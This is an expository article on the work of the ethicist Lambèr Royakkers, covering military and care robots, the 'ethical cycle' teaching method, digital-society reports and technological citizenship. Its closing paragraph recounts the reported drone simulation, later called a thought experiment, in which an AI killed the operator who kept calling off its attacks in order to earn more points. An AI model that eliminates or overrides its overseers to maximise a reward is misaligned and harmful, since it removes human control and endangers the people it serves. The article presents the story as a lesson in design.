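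The blank cheque ensures that there is somebody to punish. It is less clear that this person deserves it, because Royakkers and Olsthoorn start from the principle that responsibility requires control, and concede that nobody has enough control over a learning robot. The best defence of the blank cheque is probably that the officer controls the decision to deploy the robot. An officer who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon is to blame for risking other people's lives, but this is a different charge from having killed the civilians who died.

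It would be odd to blame a commander for a malfunction like the one in South Africa in 2007, when a robotic gun fired some five hundred explosive rounds, killing nine soldiers and injuring fourteen. According to Sparrow, once designers disclose a weakness, responsibility passes to whoever uses the weapon anyway. Royakkers and Olsthoorn answer that deploying such a weapon may itself be an unacceptable risk. They would make designers legally liable for negligence and require them to assess hazards beforehand and build in an emergency stop. Negligence presupposes a standard of care, and they found none for military robots, so they suggest borrowing from the international safety standard for industrial robots.

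They conclude that some gaps in responsibility will remain, and that governments should make them rarer by deciding what error rate is tolerable, licensing robots only after thorough tests, and specifying who is responsible for what. They note that spreading responsibility over so many people can bring back the problem of many hands.

Royakkers and Olsthoorn are sceptical of Arkin's governor, even though it consists of prohibitions and obligations derived from the laws of war, close to what Royakkers had formalised in his thesis. The laws of war need interpretation, which depends on understanding a social situation, and in their view ethics cannot be reduced to a strict code at all.

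### Robots at home, in care, on the road and in the police

The Rathenau Institute's project on robots began in January 2008 under Martijntje Smits and ended with a book for a general audience, *Overal robots* ("Robots everywhere") (Royakkers, Daemen and van Est, 2012). Its subtitle means "automation from love to death". The book covers five fields and includes interviews between chapters with experts, among them roboticists, a police innovation manager and a member of parliament who had been an army officer.

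The 2015 literature review covers the same fields in English. For each, it discusses what robots can do now and later, what ethical questions they raise, and what politicians should put on the agenda. Royakkers and van Est say they selected the most relevant articles but give no search terms or criteria, so the review is better read as an informed survey than a systematic one. The table combines the expectations and recommendations of the two works.

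| Field | Expectation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Machines that each do one chore; social robots that soon lose their charm | Investigate whether sex robots could replace human prostitution; make a law if politicians want to forbid sex with childlike robots |
| Care | Monitoring and care at a distance first, robots later | Settle privacy and consent; judge each system from the patient's point of view; train staff |
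| Traffic | Self-driving cars common from about 2030 | Debate compulsory speed limiters; prepare rules on safety and liability |
| Police | Remote-controlled robots for surveillance and explosives | Agree on principles for surveillance robots and armed robots |
| Armed forces | Drones that need their operators less and less | Ban autonomous armed robots internationally |

For all fields, Royakkers and colleagues wanted developers to involve users early and the government to set up a zone for experiments, where it would cover some of the risks. The roboticist Tijn van der Zant had told them that nobody would insure his experiments in public places.

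Royakkers and van Est doubt the usual economic case for care robots. Experience suggests that technology moves care work around more than it reduces it, so robots would not solve staff shortages. Their review cites Robert and Linda Sparrow, who think it unethical to use robots to care for old people because robots cannot give the affection they need. Royakkers and van Est do not go that far. They think a robot that helps somebody shower may increase that person's independence and self-esteem, provided the person controls it. They also ask how many minutes of human contact a day a patient is entitled to.

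They were bolder about road safety. The philosopher Bradley Strawser holds that it is wrong to order a soldier to risk death if a robot could do the job. *Overal robots* applies this "principle of unnecessary risk" to driving. More than 35,000 people a year were dying on Europe's roads, and experts thought that compulsory devices to stop cars from speeding could help to halve the number. Royakkers and colleagues wanted parliament to debate whether the government was therefore obliged to require them, but the Rathenau Instituut's summary, *Robotrevolutie vraagt om actie* (2012), says that the researchers advocated making them compulsory. It also says that citizens accept driver assistance systems, whereas the 2015 review says that public acceptance of a limiter that drivers cannot override is quite low. Both claims may be true, since people can like a warning and resent a device that stops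 them from going faster, but the limiter is the case that matters for policy.

The call for a ban on autonomous weapons is somewhat at odds with Royakkers's work with Olsthoorn. The reason given for the ban in 2012 was that humanitarian law requires somebody to be responsible for every wrong, so a human must always decide over life and death. By 2018 Royakkers and Olsthoorn thought there might be many good reasons to renounce some autonomous robots, but that unclear responsibility was probably not one of them. If they are right, the ban needs another argument. The 2015 review contains some, such as doubt about whether robots can tell civilians from fighters, and the ease with which terrorists could copy the technology.

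The review also warns that accurate weapons can still kill more civilians, because armies use them more often. On the New America Foundation's estimates, nine American drone attacks in Pakistan between 2004 and 2007 claimed 100 victims, nine of them civilians. In 2010 alone there were 118 attacks with 800 victims, including 46 civilians. So the civilian share fell from 9% to about 6%, while the number of civilians rose fivefold. (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures are much higher, at more than 750 civilians from 2004 to 2013.)

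Royakkers and van Est wanted a broad international debate, and saw a UN meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2014 as a beginning. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They gave experts two years to draft the text, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

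### The danger at home

*Just Ordinary Robots* is a heavily revised English version of *Overal robots*, in which a chapter on police and private drones replaces the one on police robots. The Eindhoven portal dates the book 2015 in its list of publications and 2016 in the profile text.

A month after it came out, Royakkers gave an interview to Cursor, the university's magazine, published as *Robotisation should not lead to dehumanization* (2015). He was seriously worried about autonomous weapons, but thought the greatest danger came from domestic robots, including care robots and sex robots. He feared that people who got used to the convenience of a companion that never disagrees would lose some of their social skills. He also feared that hospitals and nursing homes would use robots as a reason to cut staff.

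The 2015 review is more cautious, and describes similar fears in the work of the psychologist Sherry Turkle as speculation, because there had been little research on the actual effects of social robots. Pieter Jonker, a Delft roboticist who had contributed to the 2012 report, was not much worried either. He told Delta, in *Rise of the sexbots*, that he had sometimes spent days on end reading or programming and then realised that he should go out and meet people. He said it would be the same with robots. The comparison is not quite fair, since books do not offer a substitute for company.

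Royakkers also predicted in the interview that sex robots would become a craze within years, which seems to have been wrong. They have remained a niche product, and the artificial companions many people now talk to are chatbots, which have no body. His own review had contained a more accurate forecast, a "slow introduction" of sex robots in the short and medium term. The worry about companions that are too agreeable does not depend on how common sex robots become, since it also applies to chatbots.

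These worries rest on the view that some things are worth doing ourselves, even if a machine does them better. In an example used in both the report and the review, a robot plays the trumpet very well, but it would be disgraceful to let it play the Last Post at Ypres, where people sound it every day in memory of the dead of the First World War. Royakkers and van Est say the same about raising children.

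### Tools against suicide bombers

*Overal robots* had recommended value sensitive design, in which developers ask from the start what matters to the people a product will affect, and shape the product accordingly. Royakkers could observe a similar approach as chair of the ethics advisory board of SUBCOP, a European project on preventing and countering suicide bombings that ran from 2013 to 2016. In 2017 he and Marc Steen published a case study of value sensitive design in the development of tools for countering such bombings.

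A device for spotting or stopping a bomber is a hard test for the method. It should protect bystanders, but it may also intrude on the privacy of everyone in a crowd, and a mistake could injure or kill an innocent suspect. The designers also cannot ask the bomber about his values, and they can hardly consult everyone who might walk past the device.

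## Teaching engineers and the ethics of the digital society, 2007 to 2026

In 2004 Royakkers published a Dutch textbook on ethics for engineers, *Ethiek & Techniek*, with A. Pieters and Ibo van de Poel, the Delft philosopher with whom he later worked on the problem of many hands. He and van de Poel published an English textbook, *Ethics, Technology, and Engineering*, in 2011. A second edition came out in 2023, according to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Lambèr M.M. Royakkers*.

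### The ethical cycle

Van de Poel and Royakkers had already described their teaching method, the "ethical cycle", in a 2007 article, *The Ethical Cycle*. They compare moral problems to design problems. In both, nobody can fully state the problem at the start or list every possible solution, and no single scale ranks the solutions from best to worst.

They also reject the idea that one solves a moral problem by picking an ethical theory and applying it. Even people who agree that technological risks should be fairly distributed may disagree about what that means. Should everybody be equally safe, or should everybody have at least some minimum of safety? In their view theories are useful mainly because they suggest reasons that one might otherwise miss. The cycle has five phases:

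1. State the moral problem as a question. It should make clear what the problem is, whose problem it is and what makes it moral, which is usually that two values conflict.
2. Analyse the problem by listing the people with a stake in it, their interests, the values and the facts. If a fact is in dispute, the conclusion can be conditional: option A if x is true, option B if y is.
3. Think of options, and look beyond doing or not doing one particular thing.
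4. Judge each option by the main ethical theories, by intuition, and by asking whether one value dominates in this case.
5. Reflect on these judgements, which will often disagree, and choose an option for stated reasons.

One can go back at any point, and the problem often becomes clear only in a later phase.

Their example of a good third phase is the storm surge barrier in the Oosterschelde, an estuary in Zeeland. After the flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, the government planned to close the estuary with a dam. Fishermen and environmentalists objected. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would normally stay open and close only when a flood threatened. The government eventually built one, which cost much more than the dam would have.

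### Two crossings

Van de Poel and Royakkers apply the whole cycle to a case from an American textbook. David Weber, a 23-year-old engineer, is in charge of road safety in a Midwestern district. A snow plough is late, so he has $50,000 to spend before the end of the year, enough for traffic lights at one of two crossings. The table gives the main data, with the yearly effects and the risks calculated from them.

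| | City crossing | Rural crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles a day | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| Deaths a year now | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths the lights would prevent each year | 1 | 0.5 |
| Injuries they would prevent | 3 | 1.2 |
| Damage-only accidents they would prevent | 10 | −3 |
| Deaths per million vehicles now | 0.23 | 0.46 |

(The minus sign is there because lights on a fast rural road cause more rear-end collisions.)

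The problem statement is "Which of the two should David recommend?" Safety conflicts with distributive justice here. The city lights save more lives, which is why many engineering students see no moral problem, but a rural driver runs twice the risk of death at each crossing and pays roughly the same transport taxes. One could also ask whether the decision belongs to David or to the council.

In the second phase, the people with a stake are drivers and passengers, taxpayers and the council. The expected reductions are uncertain because they are averages from crossings all over the United States and may not hold for these two.

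The third phase exposes a weakness in the case. The philosopher Caroline Whitbeck had complained that the case forces a choice between two options when there are probably many, such as putting up signs at both crossings. Van de Poel and Royakkers agree and suggest asking drivers and local residents for ideas, but they continue with the original two options for the sake of illustration.

For the fourth phase they use two theories. A utilitarian adds up the benefits. The National Safety Council's prices from 1975 were $52,000 for a death, $3,000 for an injury and $440 for an accident with only damage:

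- City: 52,000 + 9,000 + 4,400 = $65,400 a year, or $15,400 after subtracting the cost of the lights.
- Rural: 26,000 + 3,600 − 1,320 = $28,280 a year, which is $21,720 less than the cost.

This sets a single year's benefits against the full cost of lights that will presumably last for many years. The rural lights would pay for themselves in under two years, so the apparent loss means little. The ranking is safe, though. The city lights prevent more accidents of every kind, so they win whatever positive prices one chooses. (The article also has a mistake here. Under a neighbouring state's weights the rural lights should score about 6, not 12.1, which is close to the result if one counts the three extra collisions as a benefit.)

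Installing lights at the rural crossing seems fairer. According to the table, they would lower the risk of death there to 0.23 per million vehicles, the same as the present level in the city.

In the fifth phase, the argument from fairness proves weaker than it looked. The risks are per vehicle, not per person, so somebody who drives through the city crossing three times a day is in more danger over a year than somebody who uses the rural one once a day. The argument also depends on what fairness requires. If it requires a minimum level of safety and both crossings already meet it, David can choose the city with a clear conscience. If it requires exactly equal safety, making the safest people less safe would count as an improvement, even if it helped nobody.

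Van de Poel and Royakkers leave the final answer open. They want the decision-maker to reach what the philosopher Norman Daniels calls wide reflective equilibrium, in which moral principles, background theories and judgements about cases fit together. Somebody who chooses the city lights on utilitarian grounds, but thinks that nobody can put a price on a life, has to revise one of these beliefs. This conflict is easy to resolve, because one can prefer the city lights for preventing more deaths, injuries and damage, without pricing anything.

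### Objections to the method

Two careful people can go through the cycle and reach different conclusions. Van de Poel and Royakkers accept this, and propose that people treat their own conclusion as provisional and then discuss it with others whom the decision affects. Followers of Jürgen Habermas would go further, since they think a moral judgement gets its legitimacy from a discussion settled by arguments rather than power. Van de Poel and Royakkers reply that people need a well-argued opinion of their own before they can have a useful discussion. That seems right for a classroom, but in David's case it leaves the rural drivers without a say unless he thinks to ask them.

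A more worrying possibility is that the method helps people rationalise. One question in the reflection phase is whether a theory supports "my intuitive opinion", and a clever student can probably find one that does. Van de Poel and Royakkers hope that using whole theories will make this harder, because a theory also has consequences for other cases, and the student may not like them. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that students who use the cycle judge better than those who don't. They developed the cycle mainly for teaching, where students' usual failing was to give no justification for their opinions, and it should at least help with that.

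### Courses

Since September 2013 Royakkers has taught in Robots Everywhere, a sequence of courses at Eindhoven that he coordinates. Its main question is how to benefit from robotics and artificial intelligence while avoiding the pitfalls. The sequence includes a project, which he teaches with five colleagues. He also began teaching a course on rational agents, robots and AI in September 2013. In September 2023 he and F. C. A. Veraart started teaching another, on the impact of technology on society. Eindhoven University of Technology lists all of these until 31 August 2026. Coursera has an instructor's page for him, *Lambèr Royakkers*, which suggests that he has also taught online.

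### Six technologies and the values they affect

Royakkers continued to work with the Rathenau Institute after the robot books, but on digital technology in general. Kool, Timmer and colleagues (2017), in *Urgent upgrade*, discussed the ethical and social issues of digitisation in response to a motion in the Dutch Senate. The colleagues were Royakkers and Rinie van Est. In 2018 the same four published a journal article that reviewed the literature on six technologies, which they grouped by the part of life that each one digitises:

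- The material world: robots and the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with an internet connection.
- The body and behaviour: biometrics, such as face recognition, and persuasive technology, which aims to change what people do.
- Social life: virtual and augmented reality, and platforms such as Uber and Airbnb.

They found that these technologies put pressure on privacy, autonomy, security, human dignity, justice and the balance of power. Their introduction also lists control of technology, which they discuss mostly under autonomy. Unlike the 2015 review of robotics, the article gives its search terms and databases, though the authors still chose which issues were most urgent.

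How biometrics affects privacy can depend on the design of the system. An electronic gate at an airport compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport, and a wine shop could use a fingerprint to check only that a customer is over eighteen, without learning the customer's name. The same techniques can identify a stranger in the street by searching a database. Mistakes can be hard to undo. One American motorist lost his driving licence because a system wrongly matched his face to somebody else's, and he needed ten days to prove who he was.

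On autonomy, the authors imagine a refrigerator that orders low-fat cheese because a sensor has found that its owner has high cholesterol. They call this technological paternalism. Andreas Spahn, a colleague in Eindhoven, had argued that persuasive technology should train people until they no longer need it, rather than keep them dependent. The four authors allow some exceptions. People may choose a compelling device for themselves, such as a parking alarm, and the danger to others may justify a device such as a speed limiter.

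They concluded that governance was best developed for privacy and data protection, where Europe had a new regulation. Supervision of discrimination, autonomy, dignity and unequal power hardly existed. Supervisors knew too little about new technologies, and citizens often did not realise how those technologies would affect them. The gap has since narrowed. A lecture at Hogeschool Utrecht (2026) lists the European AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act among the laws that now set a minimum standard.

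The article covers so much that it rarely indicates how likely a danger is. It treats a warning that frequent users of virtual reality may come to regard their own bodies as unreal much like documented events, such as Amazon's deletion of George Orwell's books from customers' e-readers. A parliament would need help to decide which dangers to deal with first.

### Cyberspace without conflict

*Cyberspace without conflict* (Hamer, van Est and Royakkers, 2019), the next report, is about security between states. It starts with an imaginary Monday morning on which hackers have broken into the Dutch tax office, banks, telecom companies and hospitals, and demand an end to sanctions against Russia. Nobody can prove who sent them. Every kind of attack in the story had already happened somewhere. The scenario raises the question of how the Netherlands should respond.

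The authors describe a ladder of escalation with three rungs. The lowest is cyber peace, in which states do not use digital means for spying, sabotage or disinformation. The highest is cyber-physical war, in which the damage is serious enough to count as an armed attack. The authors place most of what states do on the middle rung, which they call information conflict. No cyber attack had yet started a war. But the rules for information conflict were vague, because humanitarian law applies only once there is an armed conflict and states disagree about how to interpret the general principles that otherwise apply.

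The middle rung covers both routine espionage and Operation Olympic Games, a sabotage campaign attributed to Israel and the United States. A conflict can therefore get much worse without leaving that rung, so a report about de-escalation could have benefited from a finer scale.

Hamer and colleagues recommend more cooperation on security, clear international agreements (perhaps a cyber convention), responsible management of cyber weapons, independence for technology companies, and a public debate. Two of these recommendations bear on what a government should do when it discovers a flaw in widely used software. It can keep the flaw secret for use in an attack, or tell the manufacturer, who can then repair it for everyone, including the government's own citizens. Hamer and colleagues want governments to work with companies on removing flaws, and warn them against making companies weaken their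 products in secret. In May 2019 the Rathenau Instituut presented the recommendations to the Dutch parliament in *5 acties voor cybervrede*, which describes citizens as caught in the crossfire.

### Technological citizenship

Royakkers's next project, which he led from February 2020 to December 2024 with a grant from the Dutch Research Council, examined what citizens could do about cyber threats. Anne Marte Gardenier did the doctoral research and defended the thesis in Eindhoven on 10 April 2025. According to the 4TU.Ethics and Technology profile page *Anne Marte Gardenier*, the project started from the premise that citizens "do too little to ward off cyber threats", and its research question was how to make them more resilient.

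Technological citizenship is the idea that people have rights and duties concerning the technologies that shape their lives. 4TU.Ethics and Technology traces it to a 1992 article by Philip Frankenfeld, who compared these rights and duties to those of a country's citizens. Rathenau Instituut's *Technologisch burgerschap* (2025) uses van Est's later definition of it as the skill to understand and seize the opportunities of technology, and the knowledge and resilience to cope with its risks. This definition covers only what citizens should be able to do, not what others owe them.

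The framework that Gardenier and colleagues published in 2024 brings the rights back in. It divides citizenship into three spheres, each with its own political philosophy:

- In private life, the liberal view stresses rights and freedom from interference. People act here when they leave WhatsApp for a service that collects less data.
- In social life, the communitarian view stresses what people do for their communities. In the Dutch initiative PublicSpaces, broadcasters, libraries and museums help one another to move away from commercial platforms.
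- In public life, the republican view stresses taking part in politics. After the Netherlands passed a law in 2017 that let the intelligence services intercept internet traffic in bulk, a group of students organised a referendum. More people voted against the law than for it, and the government amended it.

The main case study concerns people who look for security flaws in other people's computers and report them. Gardenier (2025), in *From Criminal to Crucial Participation*, used books on Dutch hackers, newspapers, court rulings and parliamentary papers to construct a timeline from 1980 to 2022. In the 1980s hackers explored badly secured networks, some for fun, others out of political conviction. A 1993 law made this a crime. In 2013 the government published a guideline that encouraged companies to accept reports from hackers, but the guideline was voluntary and did not change the law.

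A court case the same year did more to settle what was acceptable. A patient had noticed a doctor's weak password, used it to get into a system with medical records, and told the institution. He thought the institution responded too slowly, so he went to a local broadcaster and downloaded anonymised patient data as proof. The judge considered whether he had acted in the public interest, whether he had gone further than necessary, and whether there was a less drastic way. The judge found that he had served the public interest but could have waited longer and had no need to download the data, and fined him €750.

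Prosecutors adopted the three tests, and since 2018 government policy has protected hackers who meet them, even if the company they hacked has no policy of its own. In 2019 volunteers founded the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which scans the internet for flaws and warns the owners. The volunteers filled a gap, because the government's own security centre could warn only "vital" organisations, such as water companies. After a flaw in Citrix software caused a crisis in 2020, the Dutch Safety Board called the volunteers' role crucial.

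Gardenier concludes that the usual picture of the citizen as a "deficient user", the weakest link in security, is incomplete, which is striking because the project began with more or less that picture. But the conclusion rests on a case that turned out well, and a timeline cannot show how much of the change was due to the hackers and how much to the companies, the courts and a series of alarming incidents. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Technological Citizenship* (2025) mentions another case in the thesis, nurses who help develop technology. Like the hackers, they have expertise that most people lack.

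### Should citizens have to do this?

Very few people can find a flaw in Citrix, so for everyone else a duty to be resilient means managing passwords, installing updates and reading the terms of use. The 2018 article gives good reason to doubt that this can work. Samsung's privacy policy for a smart television ran to 46 pages, and people who must keep giving permission eventually stop paying attention. The article also raises the question of whether manufacturers should bear some of the responsibility instead. The Utrecht lecture of 2026 describes a good deal of resignation among people, who say that everyone gets hacked anyway or that they are of no interest to hackers.

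The conditions for responsibility in the work on many hands support the same conclusion. It is hard to blame people for a breach if they could not have known about the flaw or had no real alternative to the product. People can leave WhatsApp, but they may lose contact with friends and family if they do, as Gardenier and colleagues recognise.

In its defence, the framework does not demand the same of everybody, and on the liberal view people may decide how active to be. Many of its examples concern citizens who put pressure on governments and companies, which can shift the burden to those better able to carry it. But a government can exploit citizens' goodwill. Dutch security now depends partly on volunteers who may stop at any time. Gardenier wants the state to give them better legal protection, but warns that turning them into a state body would destroy the independence that makes them effective.

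The Rathenau Institute is continuing the work with a project on young people, which runs from April 2025 to December 2026. According to EPTA's *Technological Citizenship*, one of the project's questions is how to tell whether technological citizenship is developing. Without an answer, it will be hard to know whether any lesson or campaign has worked.

### Professorship and public comments on AI

Royakkers became professor of Ethics of the Digital Society between October 2015, when Cursor called him an associate professor, and April 2024, when Eindhoven University of Technology's profile page, *Lambèr Royakkers*, listed the new title. The university's research portal, which lists his courses up to August 2026, gives the same title. He also belongs to a long research programme, due to end in 2028, on the ethics of socially disruptive technologies, and has advised several European projects on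 ethics.

His public remarks on AI mostly continue the themes of the robot books. He gave a plenary talk on the ethics of AI at an event in The Hague in February 2017. In October 2021 he gave an invited talk for a general audience, whose title translates as "Are we too optimistic about technological solutions?" On his university profile he says nobody should develop robots and AI, especially for autonomous decisions, without considering the consequences for society.

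On 2 June 2023 Royakkers commented on a story about a military drone. Tucker Hamilton, an American colonel, had told a conference about a simulation in which an AI earned points for destroying missile sites and killed the operator who kept calling off its attacks. The US Air Force denied that the simulation had taken place, and Hamilton then said it had been a thought experiment. The Dutch item's headline was, in translation, "AI drone that kills its principal to win? 'Instructive simulation'". Even a thought experiment like this shows a design problem, because a drone that earns points only for destroying targets can score more by killing anyone who stops it.
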